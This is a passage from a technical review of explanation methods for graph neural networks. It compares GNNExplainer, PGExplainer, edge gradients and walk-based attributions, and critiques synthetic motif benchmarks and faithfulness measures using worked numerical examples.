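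Integrated gradients assign 0.5 to every edge in both models, so unlike the plain gradient, they can't distinguish edges that can replace each other from edges that must be present together.

### How GNNExplainer learns a mask

GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph that makes the model confident of its prediction. Trying every subgraph would take far too long, so it searches over fractional edge weights:

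1. Take the part of the graph that can affect the prediction, and give each edge in it a number M_ij.
2. Turn each number into a weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid, and multiply the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix by it.
3. Run the trained GNN on this weighted graph.
4. Compute a loss, which is −log of the probability of the predicted class, plus a penalty on the size of the mask and a penalty on weights that are far from both 0 and 1.
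5. Adjust the numbers M_ij by gradient descent, and go back to step 2.
6. After the last round, drop the edges with low weights.

The method can learn a second mask over the node features in the same way. Ying and colleagues derive the loss from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the subgraph reduces uncertainty about the prediction. One step of the derivation replaces an average over random subgraphs with a single averaged graph, which is valid only if the model is convex. They say that neural networks aren't convex, and justify the step by its results in experiments.

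Each adjustment in step 5 uses an edge gradient taken at the current fractional weights instead of at 1. He and Mishne examine how closely the finished mask follows the signs of the ordinary edge gradients. The next section describes their work, which is on counting coloured neighbours.

In the first toy model, the gradient finds nothing, but a learned mask finds either a or b. Any split of a total weight of 1 between the two edges keeps the output at 1. The penalty on in-between weights favours giving all of it to one edge, and the starting values determine which. The explanation then passes the retention test perfectly and gets 0 on the deletion test. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* contains a proof that this can happen to any method that looks for the smallest subgraph with the same predicted class. On some tasks, such a subgraph has a faithfulness of exactly zero.

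### Planting motifs and scoring edges

To compare explanations, Ying and colleagues generated graphs in which they knew what determined the labels. They attached many copies of a motif to randomly chosen nodes of a base graph and labeled each node by its place in a motif.

| Dataset | Base graph | Planted motif | Node labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Barabási–Albert graph with 300 nodes | 80 "houses" of five nodes | Top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside |
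| BA-Community | Two BA-Shapes graphs | Houses | Same positions, separately for each graph |
| Tree-Cycles | Balanced binary tree with eight levels | 80 cycles of six nodes | In a cycle or not |
| Tree-Grid | The same tree | 80 grids of 3 × 3 nodes | In a grid or not |

A Barabási–Albert graph grows one node at a time, and new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many edges, so it has a few large hubs. Only BA-Community has informative node features, so in the other datasets the model has to predict the labels from the edges alone.

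The evaluation treats explanation as a classification problem in which edges inside the motif are positives and all other edges near the explained node are negatives. The explanation method should give the positives higher scores, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen motif edge outscores a randomly chosen other edge. For example, if three motif edges score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and two other edges score 0.5 and 0.1, the motif edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, for an AUC of 0.83.

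The gradient baseline, GRAD, takes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the adjacency matrix. Its one-sentence description does not specify whether edges are ranked by signed or absolute value, which matters because the signed gradient of a loss puts the evidence against the class first. The attention baseline, ATT, averages an edge's attention coefficients over the layers of a GAT. Ying and colleagues had to train a separate GAT for it, so ATT explains a different model from the other two methods. ATT also gives an edge the same score whichever node is being explained.

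A year later, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, reused these datasets to test PGExplainer. GNNExplainer fits a new mask for every prediction, whereas PGExplainer trains one small network to score edges for all predictions. For each edge, this network takes the GNN's final embeddings of the two nodes the edge connects and, for node classification, of the node being explained. During training, the scores set the probability of keeping each edge. PGExplainer samples a random graph with fractional edge weights from these probabilities, runs the GNN on it, and adjusts the small network to keep the prediction close to the original. Once trained, it can score a new graph in one pass. On BA-Shapes this took 11 milliseconds, compared with 651 for GNNExplainer, not counting PGExplainer's training time.

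Luo and colleagues added two graph-classification tasks. In BA-2motifs, each graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle, and the label depends on which one. The other task uses 4,337 molecules, with NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the motifs. Luo and colleagues call this dataset MUTAG, while others call it Mutagenicity. The AUC scores below come from a longer version of their paper, *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, and agree with the 2019 scores where the two overlap.

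| Dataset | ATT | GRAD | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.963 |
| BA-Community | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.836 | 0.945 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.612 | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0.907 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.674 | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.926 |
| MUTAG | 0.765 | 0.783 | 0.727 | 0.873 |

GRAD came second to GNNExplainer on all four of the original datasets, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Ying and colleagues report gains of up to 43.0%, and 17.1% on average, but the 43.0% is the gain over attention on Tree-Grid. GNNExplainer's gain over GRAD is 31% on Tree-Grid, about 5% on both BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, and 13% on average across the four datasets. GRAD beat GNNExplainer on the molecules.

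Luo and colleagues also included a version that computes gradients for nodes and gives each edge the average of its two endpoints' values. It did better than GRAD on BA-2motifs (0.773 against 0.717) but much worse on the molecules (0.653 against 0.783).

### How stable the scores are

These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Later benchmarks, covered below, compare more methods and measure different things, and the ranking changed even when people repeated the tests on the original datasets.

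*DEGREE* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports AUCs for GNNExplainer of 0.832 on BA-Shapes and 0.862 on Tree-Cycles, which are lower than in the 2019 paper and below GRAD's on both datasets. But its GRAD scores on the synthetic datasets match the 2019 ones to the third decimal, which suggests that Feng and colleagues copied them. If so, their table compares explanations of different trained models. The table also swaps the GRAD and attention scores on Tree-Grid, where *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021) lists 0.667 for GRAD, as the 2019 paper does.

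The choice of GNN can matter more than the choice of explanation method. The longer PGExplainer paper compares the two learned methods again, without GRAD, on a standard GCN instead of the GNN from 2019. GNNExplainer's AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.540 on Tree-Cycles and from 0.742 to 0.498, no better than chance, on BA-2motifs. PGExplainer's rose from 0.963 to 0.999 on BA-Shapes but fell from 0.907 to 0.683 on Tree-Grid. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan and colleagues retested several methods on BA-Shapes and BA-Community and also found that PGExplainer performed worse than originally reported.

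The GCN classified 94% of the test nodes in Tree-Cycles correctly, so it had learned the task. An AUC of 0.540 could mean that GNNExplainer failed to find the edges the GCN used, or that the GCN used edges other than the planted ones, and the AUC alone doesn't show which.

### Why a high score shows plausibility more than faithfulness

A planted motif determines the label in the data, but the model may need only part of it. A house motif, for example, is a triangle on top of a square that share an edge. According to *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021), the triangle or the square alone is often enough for the model to make its prediction.

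Suppose a model recognises houses by the square, and an explanation method correctly gives the square's four edges a score of 1 and every other edge 0. The two roof edges then tie with the edges outside the house. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 4/6 + (2/6)/2 = 0.83, which is lower than GRAD's 0.882 on BA-Shapes even though the explanation is perfect. If the model used only the triangle, a perfect explanation would have an AUC of 0.75. A method that highlighted the whole house would score 1 in both cases, by including edges that the model does not use.

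Tree-Cycles allows an even simpler shortcut. Most nodes in a binary tree have one or three edges, and most nodes in a cycle have two. A model could therefore get most labels right by counting the edges at each node, without detecting cycles. A faithful explanation for a cycle node would then consist of the node's two edges, with an AUC of 0.67.

The usual reference for problems of this kind is *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists several besides redundant evidence, including that a model can treat a class as its default. On BA-2motifs, a model might predict "house" unless it finds a cycle. It would classify every graph correctly, but no edge in a house graph would be the reason for its prediction. A faithful method that scored 1 on the cycle graphs and 0.5 (chance) on the house graphs would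 average 0.75. GRAD and GNNExplainer scored 0.717 and 0.742 on this dataset. These scores are consistent with a default class but don't show that the model had one.

A method can also score well without using the model. The explained node usually sits inside a motif, so ranking edges closer to that node higher puts many motif edges near the top. In Tree-Grid, all the edges within three steps of some nodes belong to the grid, so a three-layer GNN would leave no wrong edges to rank for those nodes. Feng and colleagues therefore used a four-layer GNN for this dataset.

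*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* also points out that AUC is a generous measure, because other edges far outnumber motif edges. With six motif edges and 600 others, an AUC of 0.95 means that on average 30 wrong edges outrank each motif edge. The top six edges could then include no motif edges, which is a poor result for anyone who wants to look at the explanatory subgraph.

For real molecules, researchers disagree about what a correct explanation is. Ying and colleagues count it as a success that GNNExplainer highlights carbon rings along with NO₂ and NH₂ groups. Luo and colleagues count the rings as a mistake because they are common in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules. By that standard, the NO₂ and NH₂ groups they treat as correct are also doubtful, since *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports that 32% of the non-mutagenic molecules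 contain at least one of them.

Planted motifs are still useful for catching gross failures. In a retraining experiment described in a later section, *GInX-Eval* found that the planted edges in datasets with annotated motifs carried information the model needed. A method that ranks those edges no better than chance therefore probably has a problem. Small differences between two good scores, such as 0.882 and 0.925, are weak evidence of which method is more faithful.

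### Joint effects in more recent work

Researchers are still working on the problem of edges that matter jointly. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in a nitro group, whose joint contribution exceeds the sum of their separate ones. The paper measures contributions by deletion, so this example matches the first toy model above, where deleting either edge alone leaves the output unchanged and deleting both lowers it by 1. By contrast, in the cycle that Ying and colleagues describe, the separate effects add up to more than the joint one.

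The SeeExplainer method splits a graph into groups of nodes around the nodes with the most edges. It deletes each group, and each edge between groups, one at a time. The explanation includes every group or edge whose deletion lowers the output by more than deleting a single edge does on average. Deleting whole groups can reveal edges that substitute for each other, if they are in the same group. Neither occlusion nor edge gradients can do this.

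Chen and colleagues test SeeExplainer only on real datasets, without planted motifs. Their six baselines don't include plain edge gradients or integrated gradients. The closest are Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network instead of derivatives. On 4,337 molecules with a GIN, SeeExplainer's deletion score minus its retention score was 0.79, compared with 0.56 for EiG-Search and 0.16 for Grad-CAM.

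These explanations may differ in size. Chen and colleagues average each method's results over five sparsity levels, from 0.5 to 0.9. SeeExplainer picks its own subgraph regardless of the level, so its score is the same at all five to about nine decimal places, while EiG-Search's explanation changes with how many edges it may keep. The effect of a large group of edges also easily exceeds the average effect of a single edge. Some of SeeExplainer's lead could therefore come from showing more of the graph.

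## Counting coloured neighbours

Datasets with planted motifs mark certain edges as the explanation, but a model may not use those edges. In 2021 Faber and colleagues, who had listed this and other problems with the motif datasets, built three synthetic tests meant to avoid them. In one, a model must predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The rule is simple enough to check against the model's weights, and some edges count against the answer, unlike the edges in a planted house motif. In 2025 He, Mishne and colleagues reused the test to study how GNNExplainer's learned mask relates to edge gradients.

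### A model with a simple rule

Faber and colleagues called the test "negative evidence", though the dataset is named "saturation" in their code. If the model predicts "red", each red neighbour is evidence for the prediction, each blue neighbour is evidence against it, and grey neighbours are irrelevant.

According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), a benchmark of GNN explainers, the 2021 comparison covered saliency, occlusion, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, which fits a simpler probabilistic model around each prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports that no method did well on all three tests. On the coloured neighbours, GNNExplainer could not distinguish negative evidence from irrelevant evidence.

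He and colleagues generated four graphs for training and a fifth for testing. Each has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey. Their model has one layer, which adds up the neighbours' messages with no nonlinear step, and it classified every test node correctly.

The design avoids the loopholes in the motif datasets. The model has no bias term, so it can't default to one colour, and it ignores the node's own colour. Because it has only one layer, every edge that affects a prediction touches the node in question, so a method gains nothing by merely favouring nearby edges. He and colleagues also penalised large weights during training to encourage the model to learn the intended rule rather than, for example, a small preference about grey neighbours.

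Consider a node with three red neighbours, one blue and two grey. If the model has learned weights of +1 for red, −1 for blue and 0 for grey, its logit for "red" is 3 − 1 = 2 and the probability is 0.88. The gradients of the logit for the red, blue and grey edges are 1, −1 and 0. Because the logit is linear in the edges, each gradient equals the amount by which the logit falls when that edge is deleted, and the effects of deleting several edges add up. Edge gradients are therefore exactly faithful in this example, so it is more useful for examining how GNNExplainer behaves.

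### Why the learned mask follows the sign

GNNExplainer starts with fractional edge weights and adjusts them to increase the model's confidence in its prediction. For a one-layer linear model, He and colleagues prove that the best subgraph by this criterion contains exactly the edges with positive gradients. The output is a sum with one term per edge, so confidence is highest when the sum includes every positive term and no negative ones. For the node above, the best subgraph consists of the three red edges.

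Their more general result applies to any GNN that chooses between two classes, but it considers one edge at a time and holds the other weights fixed. Let ω be the weight of that edge, z the logit for the predicted class and p = σ(z) its probability. The proof is short:

1. GNNExplainer minimises −log p, leaving its penalties aside for now.
2. The sigmoid and the logarithm both increase, so −log p falls whenever z rises.
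3. Suppose the gradient ∂z/∂ω is positive at every ω from 0 to 1. Then z rises all the way, −log p is lowest at ω = 1, and GNNExplainer keeps the edge.
4. Suppose the gradient is negative at every ω from 0 to 1. Then z falls all the way, −log p is lowest at ω = 0, and GNNExplainer drops the edge.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. An edge with a gradient of 3 and an edge with a gradient of 0.1 both have a best weight of 1, although the larger gradient moves the weight towards 1 faster.

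The condition also guarantees that the edge gradient and the occlusion score have the same sign, because if z keeps rising as ω goes from 0 to 1, removing the edge must lower z. The two may still differ greatly in size.

GNNExplainer's penalties complicate the picture. The penalty on the size of the mask adds a constant α to the derivative of the loss for every edge, so a weight grows only if

(1 − p) · ∂z/∂ω > α

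The grey edges have gradients of about 0, so the prediction pushes their weights neither up nor down, and the penalty drives them to 0. The penalty can also lower the weights of useful edges when the model is very confident. With α = 0.001, a node with eight red neighbours and no blue ones has a logit of 8 when all weights are 1. Then 1 − p is about 0.0003, which is less than α, so GNNExplainer would lower the weights until they add up to about 6.9, although all eight edges support the answer equally.

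The entropy penalty pushes each weight ω towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer, and has no effect at exactly ω = 0.5. Since the starting weights average 0.5, He and colleagues argue that on average the penalty only speeds up a move that the gradient has already begun. But individual edges can start above or below 0.5. With the settings they use for a later experiment (0.005 for size and 1 for entropy), the formulas imply that an irrelevant edge starting at 0.6 would drift up to 1 in a graph with 50 edges and down to 0 in a graph with 100. The entropy penalty can't have affected the results for the coloured neighbours, because He and colleagues switched it off there.

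### Testing the prediction

To test the theory, He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer's masks with Positive Gradients, the baseline that gives an edge 1 if its gradient exceeds a cutoff and 0 otherwise. For this test they set the cutoff to 0.001, the same value as the size penalty. On the example node, the theory predicts these scores:

| Edge to | Edge gradient | Positive Gradients | Learned mask | Learned mask for "blue" | Difference of the two masks |
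|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red neighbour (three) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue neighbour (one) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Grey neighbour (two) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They measured agreement by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two methods' edge scores treated as vectors. It is 1 when one set of scores is a positive multiple of the other. When the scores are non-negative, it can't fall below 0, and even poor explanations can get fairly high values. On the example node, a mask that keeps all six edges has a similarity of 0.71 to Positive Gradients, and the raw edge gradients have a similarity of 0.87.

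Over the test nodes, the similarity between GNNExplainer's masks and Positive Gradients averaged 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.003. In this setting, GNNExplainer's iterative search gives almost exactly the same result as one backward pass and a cutoff.

He and colleagues then reversed the target class, using GNNExplainer to find edges that make the model confident of the class it did not predict. As expected from the table, the mask now kept the negative evidence. Subtracting the reversed mask from the original gave scores with an average similarity of 0.974 to the raw edge gradients. This can remedy the fault that Faber and colleagues observed, but it takes two optimisations to recover what the gradient shows directly.

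The subtraction works this well partly because every coloured neighbour matters equally, so the gradients' signs contain nearly all the information. If three edges had gradients of 3, 0.1 and −1, even the ideal difference of the two masks (1, 1 and −1) would have a similarity of only 0.75 to the gradients.

In another version of the test, nodes could be red, blue or green. The scores from GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients were as close as before, with an average similarity of 0.998. But the raw gradients no longer gave negative scores to edges to neighbours of other colours, because with a separate logit for each colour the model can count the red neighbours for "red", the blue ones for "blue" and the green ones for "green". A blue neighbour then has no effect on the logit for "red", but it still makes "red" less probable by raising the logit for "blue".

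The choice of output to differentiate therefore determines whether the gradient shows negative evidence. For a node with three red neighbours, one blue and one green, the logits would be 3, 1 and 1. The gradient of the "red" logit is 1 for a red edge and 0 for the others. The gradient of the margin is 1 for a red edge and −0.5 for the blue and green edges. Reversing the target class is also less straightforward here, since "red" no longer has a single opposite.

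### Real datasets

The proofs assume a sum over neighbours and two classes, and the first also assumes a single linear layer. To see whether the pattern holds beyond these assumptions, He and colleagues tested the same 120 GCN, GAT and GIN models on which they counted sign changes. The models have one to five layers and cover eight datasets. Five datasets are for node classification: the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, and networks of web pages from Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin. The other three are for graph classification: MUTAG (molecules), PROTEINS (proteins) and Graph-SST2 (sentences represented as graphs).

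They again averaged the similarity to Positive Gradients over the test examples, this time with a cutoff of 0. For comparison, they included random scores and a mask that keeps every edge. They conclude that GNNExplainer's masks resemble Positive Gradients on real data too, and that GNNExplainer is therefore insensitive to the size of the gradients. For a two-layer GCN's prediction on one paper in Cora, the similarity was 0.957.

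That number is less impressive next to the scores of the comparison masks. A mask that keeps every edge has a similarity to Positive Gradients equal to the square root of the share of edges with positive gradients. If 92% of the edges near a node have positive gradients, this mask scores 0.96, even though it doesn't distinguish between edges.

Some of the models were also poor. Accuracy was 80% to 84% on Cora, but on Texas it ranged from 24% to 65% depending on the architecture and depth. Three of the deeper GATs, one on PROTEINS and two on Graph-SST2, had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the test graphs. This suggests that they give every graph the same output, in which case no edge is evidence for a prediction. Comparing two explainers on a poor model is still valid, since both explain the same model, but agreement on a model that has learned nothing is little evidence of agreement on models worth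 explaining.

### Gradients that change sign

The result about signs requires that the gradient never change sign between ω = 0 and ω = 1, which He and colleagues call a strong condition. They counted sign changes and found that the condition holds for most edges in node classification, though for slightly fewer as the networks become more nonlinear, and for almost none in graph classification.

How much a change of sign matters depends on where it happens. Two made-up outputs illustrate this, with all weights but one fixed:

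| Output | Gradient at ω = 1 | Gradient at ω = 0.5 | Change in output when the edge is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ω − 0.3)² | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.40 |
| (ω − 0.7)² | 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.40 |

Two edges can both have a gradient that is positive at ω = 1 and turns negative closer to 0. If the sign changes at 0.3, a GNNExplainer mask that starts at 0.5 climbs to 1, so GNNExplainer agrees with the edge gradient that the edge supports the prediction. Both are right, because deleting the edge lowers the output. If the sign changes at 0.7, the mask falls to 0 while Positive Gradients keeps the edge. Here GNNExplainer is right, because deleting the edge raises the output. A count of all sign changes therefore can't show how often the gradient at 1 is misleading, and a count of those above ω = 0.5 would be more informative.

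In most of their networks, more gradients changed from positive to negative than from negative to positive. He and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer may still keep the edges that are positive at ω = 1 and discard the negative ones, because its penalties favour a sparse mask of zeros and ones. That would explain why the masks stay similar to Positive Gradients despite the sign changes, but the team did not test this explanation separately.

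The difference between node and graph classification may not be caused by the task. The graph classifiers averaged over all nodes and used layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network. Rescaling makes the effect of one edge depend on everything else in a node's value, and it could well produce sign changes by itself. Training node classifiers with layer normalisation would help separate the two explanations.

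### What is left of the 2019 objection

He and colleagues' result weakens the contrast that Ying and colleagues drew in 2019 between GNNExplainer and gradients, because GNNExplainer's optimisation follows edge gradients at every step. Compared with a plain edge gradient, GNNExplainer adds information about what happens at weights below 1 but loses most of the information about size.

For node classification, looking at lower edge weights seems to help little. If the gradient rarely changes sign, doing so rarely changes whether an edge is judged to support the prediction. Even for a steep jump like σ(20(ω − 0.5)), the gradient stays positive. At ω = 1 it is only 0.0009, which badly understates the edge's importance and would put it near the bottom of a ranking by size. Positive Gradients with a cutoff of 0 still keeps the edge, as GNNExplainer does, but the cutoff of 0.001 from the coloured-neighbour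 test would narrowly exclude it.

The objection still holds when the output is flat at ω = 1. The edge's gradient is then exactly 0, so no treatment of signs can recover the edge, whereas a mask that passes through lower weights can detect the slope there. The objection is also stronger for graph classification, where the gradient at ω = 1 often has a different sign from the gradient at some lower weight.

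Losing information about size affects top-N selection. If the learned mask gives ten supporting edges weights close to 1, the top three are determined by small leftover differences, some of which come from the starting values. The edge gradient at least ranks the ten by their local effect. He and colleagues suggest that this may be why edge gradients have beaten GNNExplainer on some real datasets.

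The proof changes one weight at a time, so it doesn't cover joint effects, the other part of the 2019 argument. GNNExplainer changes all the weights together, but that doesn't always help. In the earlier example, the output is ReLU(ω_a + ω_b − 1) and both edges are necessary. With either weight fixed at 1, the output rises with the other, so by the proof, each edge should be kept. But if both weights start at 0.45, their sum is below 1, so the output and both gradients are 0, and the size penalty shrinks both weights to 0. If both started at 0.55, they would rise. The plain edge gradient doesn't depend on a starting point.

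### Agreement between explainers

GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients agree almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.998, but this doesn't show that they are faithful. For the node with three red neighbours, one blue and two grey, both methods give the blue edge the same score as the grey ones, although deleting it changes the logit by as much as deleting a red edge does. Keeping only the three red edges raises the probability of "red" from 0.88 to 0.95, so the explanation makes the model look more confident than it was.

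Language model researchers have argued over the same inference. Several papers had judged attention weights by their correlation with other importance scores. *Order in the Court* (Neely et al., 2021) compared a wider range of explanation methods, found low agreement overall, and concluded that such correlations don't measure quality unless a ground-truth ranking is available. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) adds that similar explanations can have poorly correlated rankings, and that the approach assumes a single ideal explanation without justification.

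Both papers mostly explain why a method should not be rejected because of disagreement, but agreement should not vindicate a method either. This is especially true here because GNNExplainer computes its mask from edge gradients, so the two methods should be expected to agree, and their agreement adds little independent evidence.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and the model. Two explainers can agree without either matching the model, so testing faithfulness requires changing the graph and observing the model's output. Even that may not settle which explanation is better, since the paper shows that existing measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

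For the coloured neighbours, the evidence that edge gradients are faithful comes from the arithmetic of a linear model, where an edge's gradient equals the effect of deleting it. He and colleagues' experiments on real data did not include a deletion or retention test, so they compare GNNExplainer with the gradients but do not measure how well either identifies the edges that a five-layer GAT relies on.

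## Tracing infection paths with one gradient per edge and layer

The edge a–b in the four-node graph has a gradient twice as large as the effect of deleting it, because the model uses the edge in both of its layers. He and Mishne also study a version in which every edge has a separate weight in each layer. In a linear model, the gradient for each of these weights equals the effect of deleting that edge from that layer alone. These gradients can also show how information travels through the graph, which He and Mishne tested on a task where the correct explanation is a path.

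### One weight per edge and layer

Unrolling a GNN layer by layer gives its computation graph, which has one copy of each node for the starting values and another for every layer. An arc from i to j in the input graph becomes an arc from i's copy in one layer to j's copy in the next. In the four-node graph with starting values of 1, 2, 5 and 10, only five arcs affect the output at a: a→b, a→c and d→c in layer 1, and b→a and c→a in layer 2.

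Let ω¹ and ω² be the weights in the two layers, x_i the starting values and h_j the values after the first layer. Then

h_j = Σ_i ω¹_ij · x_i

Φ = Σ_j ω²_ja · h_j

and the per-layer gradients are

∂Φ/∂ω¹_ij = ω²_ja · x_i

∂Φ/∂ω²_ja = h_j

The ordinary model has one weight for both layers, so ω¹_ij = ω²_ij = ω_ij. By the chain rule, its edge gradient is the sum of the two:

∂Φ/∂ω_ij = ∂Φ/∂ω¹_ij + ∂Φ/∂ω²_ij

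This last step doesn't require the model to be linear. With more layers, the sum has more terms, but one forward and one backward pass still compute all the scores.

| Arc | Gradient in layer 1 | Gradient in layer 2 | Edge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| a→b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b→a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a→c | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c→a | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| d→c | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| c→d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 12 | 12 | 24 |

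Each layer's gradients add up to the output, 12. The ordinary edge gradients add up to 24 because they count the output once per layer.

In a linear model, every route from a starting value to the output crosses exactly one arc in each layer, so the output is a linear function of any one layer's weights when the other layers are held fixed. He and Mishne conclude that the per-layer gradient equals per-layer occlusion, the fall in output from deleting the arc in that layer only. Deleting several arcs from the same layer lowers the output by the sum of their scores, but this doesn't hold across layers. For example, the arcs a→b in layer 1 and b→a in layer 2 each score 1, but deleting both lowers the output by only 1 because they lie on the same route.

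Deleting an edge from one layer changes the model's computation in a way that no change to the graph could, since a molecule can't have a bond in layer 2 and lack it in layer 1. The equality therefore makes per-layer gradients faithful to individual steps of the computation, but finding out what the model would predict without the bond still requires deleting it from every layer. For the equality to hold in GCN and GAT, the weight must also multiply the finished message. Di Mauro and colleagues also describe applying the weight before normalisation, but that changes the coefficients too.

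### What ReLU changes

Suppose a node receives messages of 3 and −2 and applies ReLU to the sum, which gives an output of 1. The edge gradients are 3 and −2. Deleting the second message raises the output to 3, as its gradient predicts. Deleting the first lowers the output by 1 instead of the predicted 3, because ReLU turns negative sums into 0. With messages of 1 and −2, the output and both gradients are 0, although deleting the second message would raise the output to 1.

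In ReLU networks without bias terms, each layer's scores still add up to the output, although He and Mishne write that this stops being true once the network has nonlinearities. In the first example, the gradients add up to 3 − 2 = 1, the correct output. In general, doubling all the weights in one layer of such a network doubles the output, so that layer's gradients sum to the output. With ReLU, however, a single score may no longer match the effect of the corresponding deletion.

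To extend their result, the team assumes, as theoretical work on deep networks has done, that every ReLU unit is active with the same probability, independently of the others. On average, each unit then multiplies its input by a constant, so the network behaves like a linear one with a rescaled output. The rescaling is the same for every edge, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

This is a reason to expect per-layer gradients and occlusion to agree roughly over many predictions, but it doesn't guarantee that they agree on any particular one. The assumption is also not strictly true, because whether a unit is active depends on the messages that reach it, so deleting an edge can switch the unit on or off.

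### Splitting the output over walks

A per-layer score can still combine several routes. The arc c→a scores 11 in layer 2 because two routes end with it, one that starts at a and carries 1 and one that starts at d and carries 10. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, score the routes themselves, which they call walks. Their gradient version, GNN-GI, works backwards from the output:

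1. Differentiate the output with respect to the weight of the walk's last arc, and multiply by that weight.
2. Differentiate the result with respect to the weight of the arc before it, and multiply again.
3. Continue to the first layer.

For the walk d→c→a, the first step gives 11, the value that c holds after one round. The second step picks out the part of that value that came from d, which is 10. The three walks that end at node a have scores of 1, 1 and 10. An arc's gradient in a given layer is the sum of the scores of all walks that cross the arc in that layer.

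GNN-GI scores add up to the output only if the network has no bias terms, and gradients become noisy in deep networks. For these reasons, Schnake and colleagues prefer GNN-LRP, which replaces each gradient step with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes a score back through the network by dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The parameter γ gives positive contributions extra weight, and setting it to 0 makes GNN-LRP equivalent to GNN-GI.

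To compare methods, they added nodes to an empty graph in the order each explanation suggested and averaged the model's output over the steps, so a higher score is better. With a GCN trained on synthetic graphs, GNN-LRP scored 2.72, GNNExplainer 2.65, GNN-GI 1.86 and random order 0.75. GNN-GI, which uses gradients to score walks instead of edges, also scored lower than GNNExplainer on a GIN and on a sentiment classifier, but slightly higher on SchNet, a network that predicts molecular properties.

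*GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) also writes the output as a sum of products, but divides each product equally among its factors. If the output contains the term 10 · A₁₁ · A₁₂ · A₂₃, deleting any of the three edges removes the whole term, so each edge gets 10/3. If A₁₁ also appears in a second three-edge term with value 8, its total is 10/3 + 8/3 = 6. In the four-node graph, dividing each walk's score equally between its two arcs gives 6 for a–c, 5 for c–d and 1 for a–b, the same scores as integrated gradients.

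He and Mishne prove that the products in GOAt are GNN-GI scores for walks through individual neurons. GOAt also treats the state of each ReLU unit as a factor with its own share of the credit, which it divides equally among all the inputs that could have influenced the unit. This keeps the total correct but assigns credit crudely, since a single edge may have determined whether the unit was active. The GOAt paper compares the method with six other explainers in deletion tests, but none of them ranks edges by plain gradients.

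Listing all the walks takes a lot of computation because their number multiplies with every layer. If each node has four incoming arcs, a four-layer model has 4⁴ = 256 walks ending at any node. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* computes the total score of a subgraph without listing every walk. FlowX, a related method, treats the messages' routes as players in a cooperative game and estimates each one's share by sampling, which is still computationally intensive according to *FSX* (2026).

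### The infection experiment

He and Mishne tested path explanations on a task adapted from Faber and colleagues. They generated random directed graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, with about four incoming arcs per node. The model, a four-layer ReLU network that sums its messages, predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected node, with six classes from 0 to "5 or more". After training on four graphs, it classified every node correctly in a fifth graph.

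The true explanation for a node at distance 3 is the path of three arcs from the infected node. He and Mishne left out nodes in the "5 or more" class, which have no such path, and nodes with more than one shortest path. The second exclusion avoids ambiguity but also removes the cases where either of two paths would be enough, which gradients handle worst. The path is also only part of the evidence, because predicting 3 instead of 2 requires information that no infected node is closer, and that information comes in over many other arcs.

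*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents AMP-ave, a search for the highest-scoring walk that avoids listing every walk. It works back from the output, keeps only the best onward route from each node in each layer, and compares routes using an approximation that averages over the neurons in a node. He and Mishne's search goes through the computation graph in the same way but multiplies the gradient matrices along the route instead of averaging. It recovered 99.07% of the true infection paths, against 91.12% for AMP-ave, and both took about eight seconds.

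He and Mishne call their search exact, but their pseudocode also keeps only one onward route per node and layer, which can discard the best walk. Suppose a node holds two numbers, 4 and 3, and has two routes to the output, one carrying only the 4 and the other only the 3. The search keeps the route for the 4. But if the 4 came from two neighbours that sent 2 each, and the 3 came from a single neighbour, the best complete walk is worth 3 and the search has already dropped it. Only several hundred walks end at any node in these graphs, so He and Mishne could have scored them all and measured how often the search misses the best walk.

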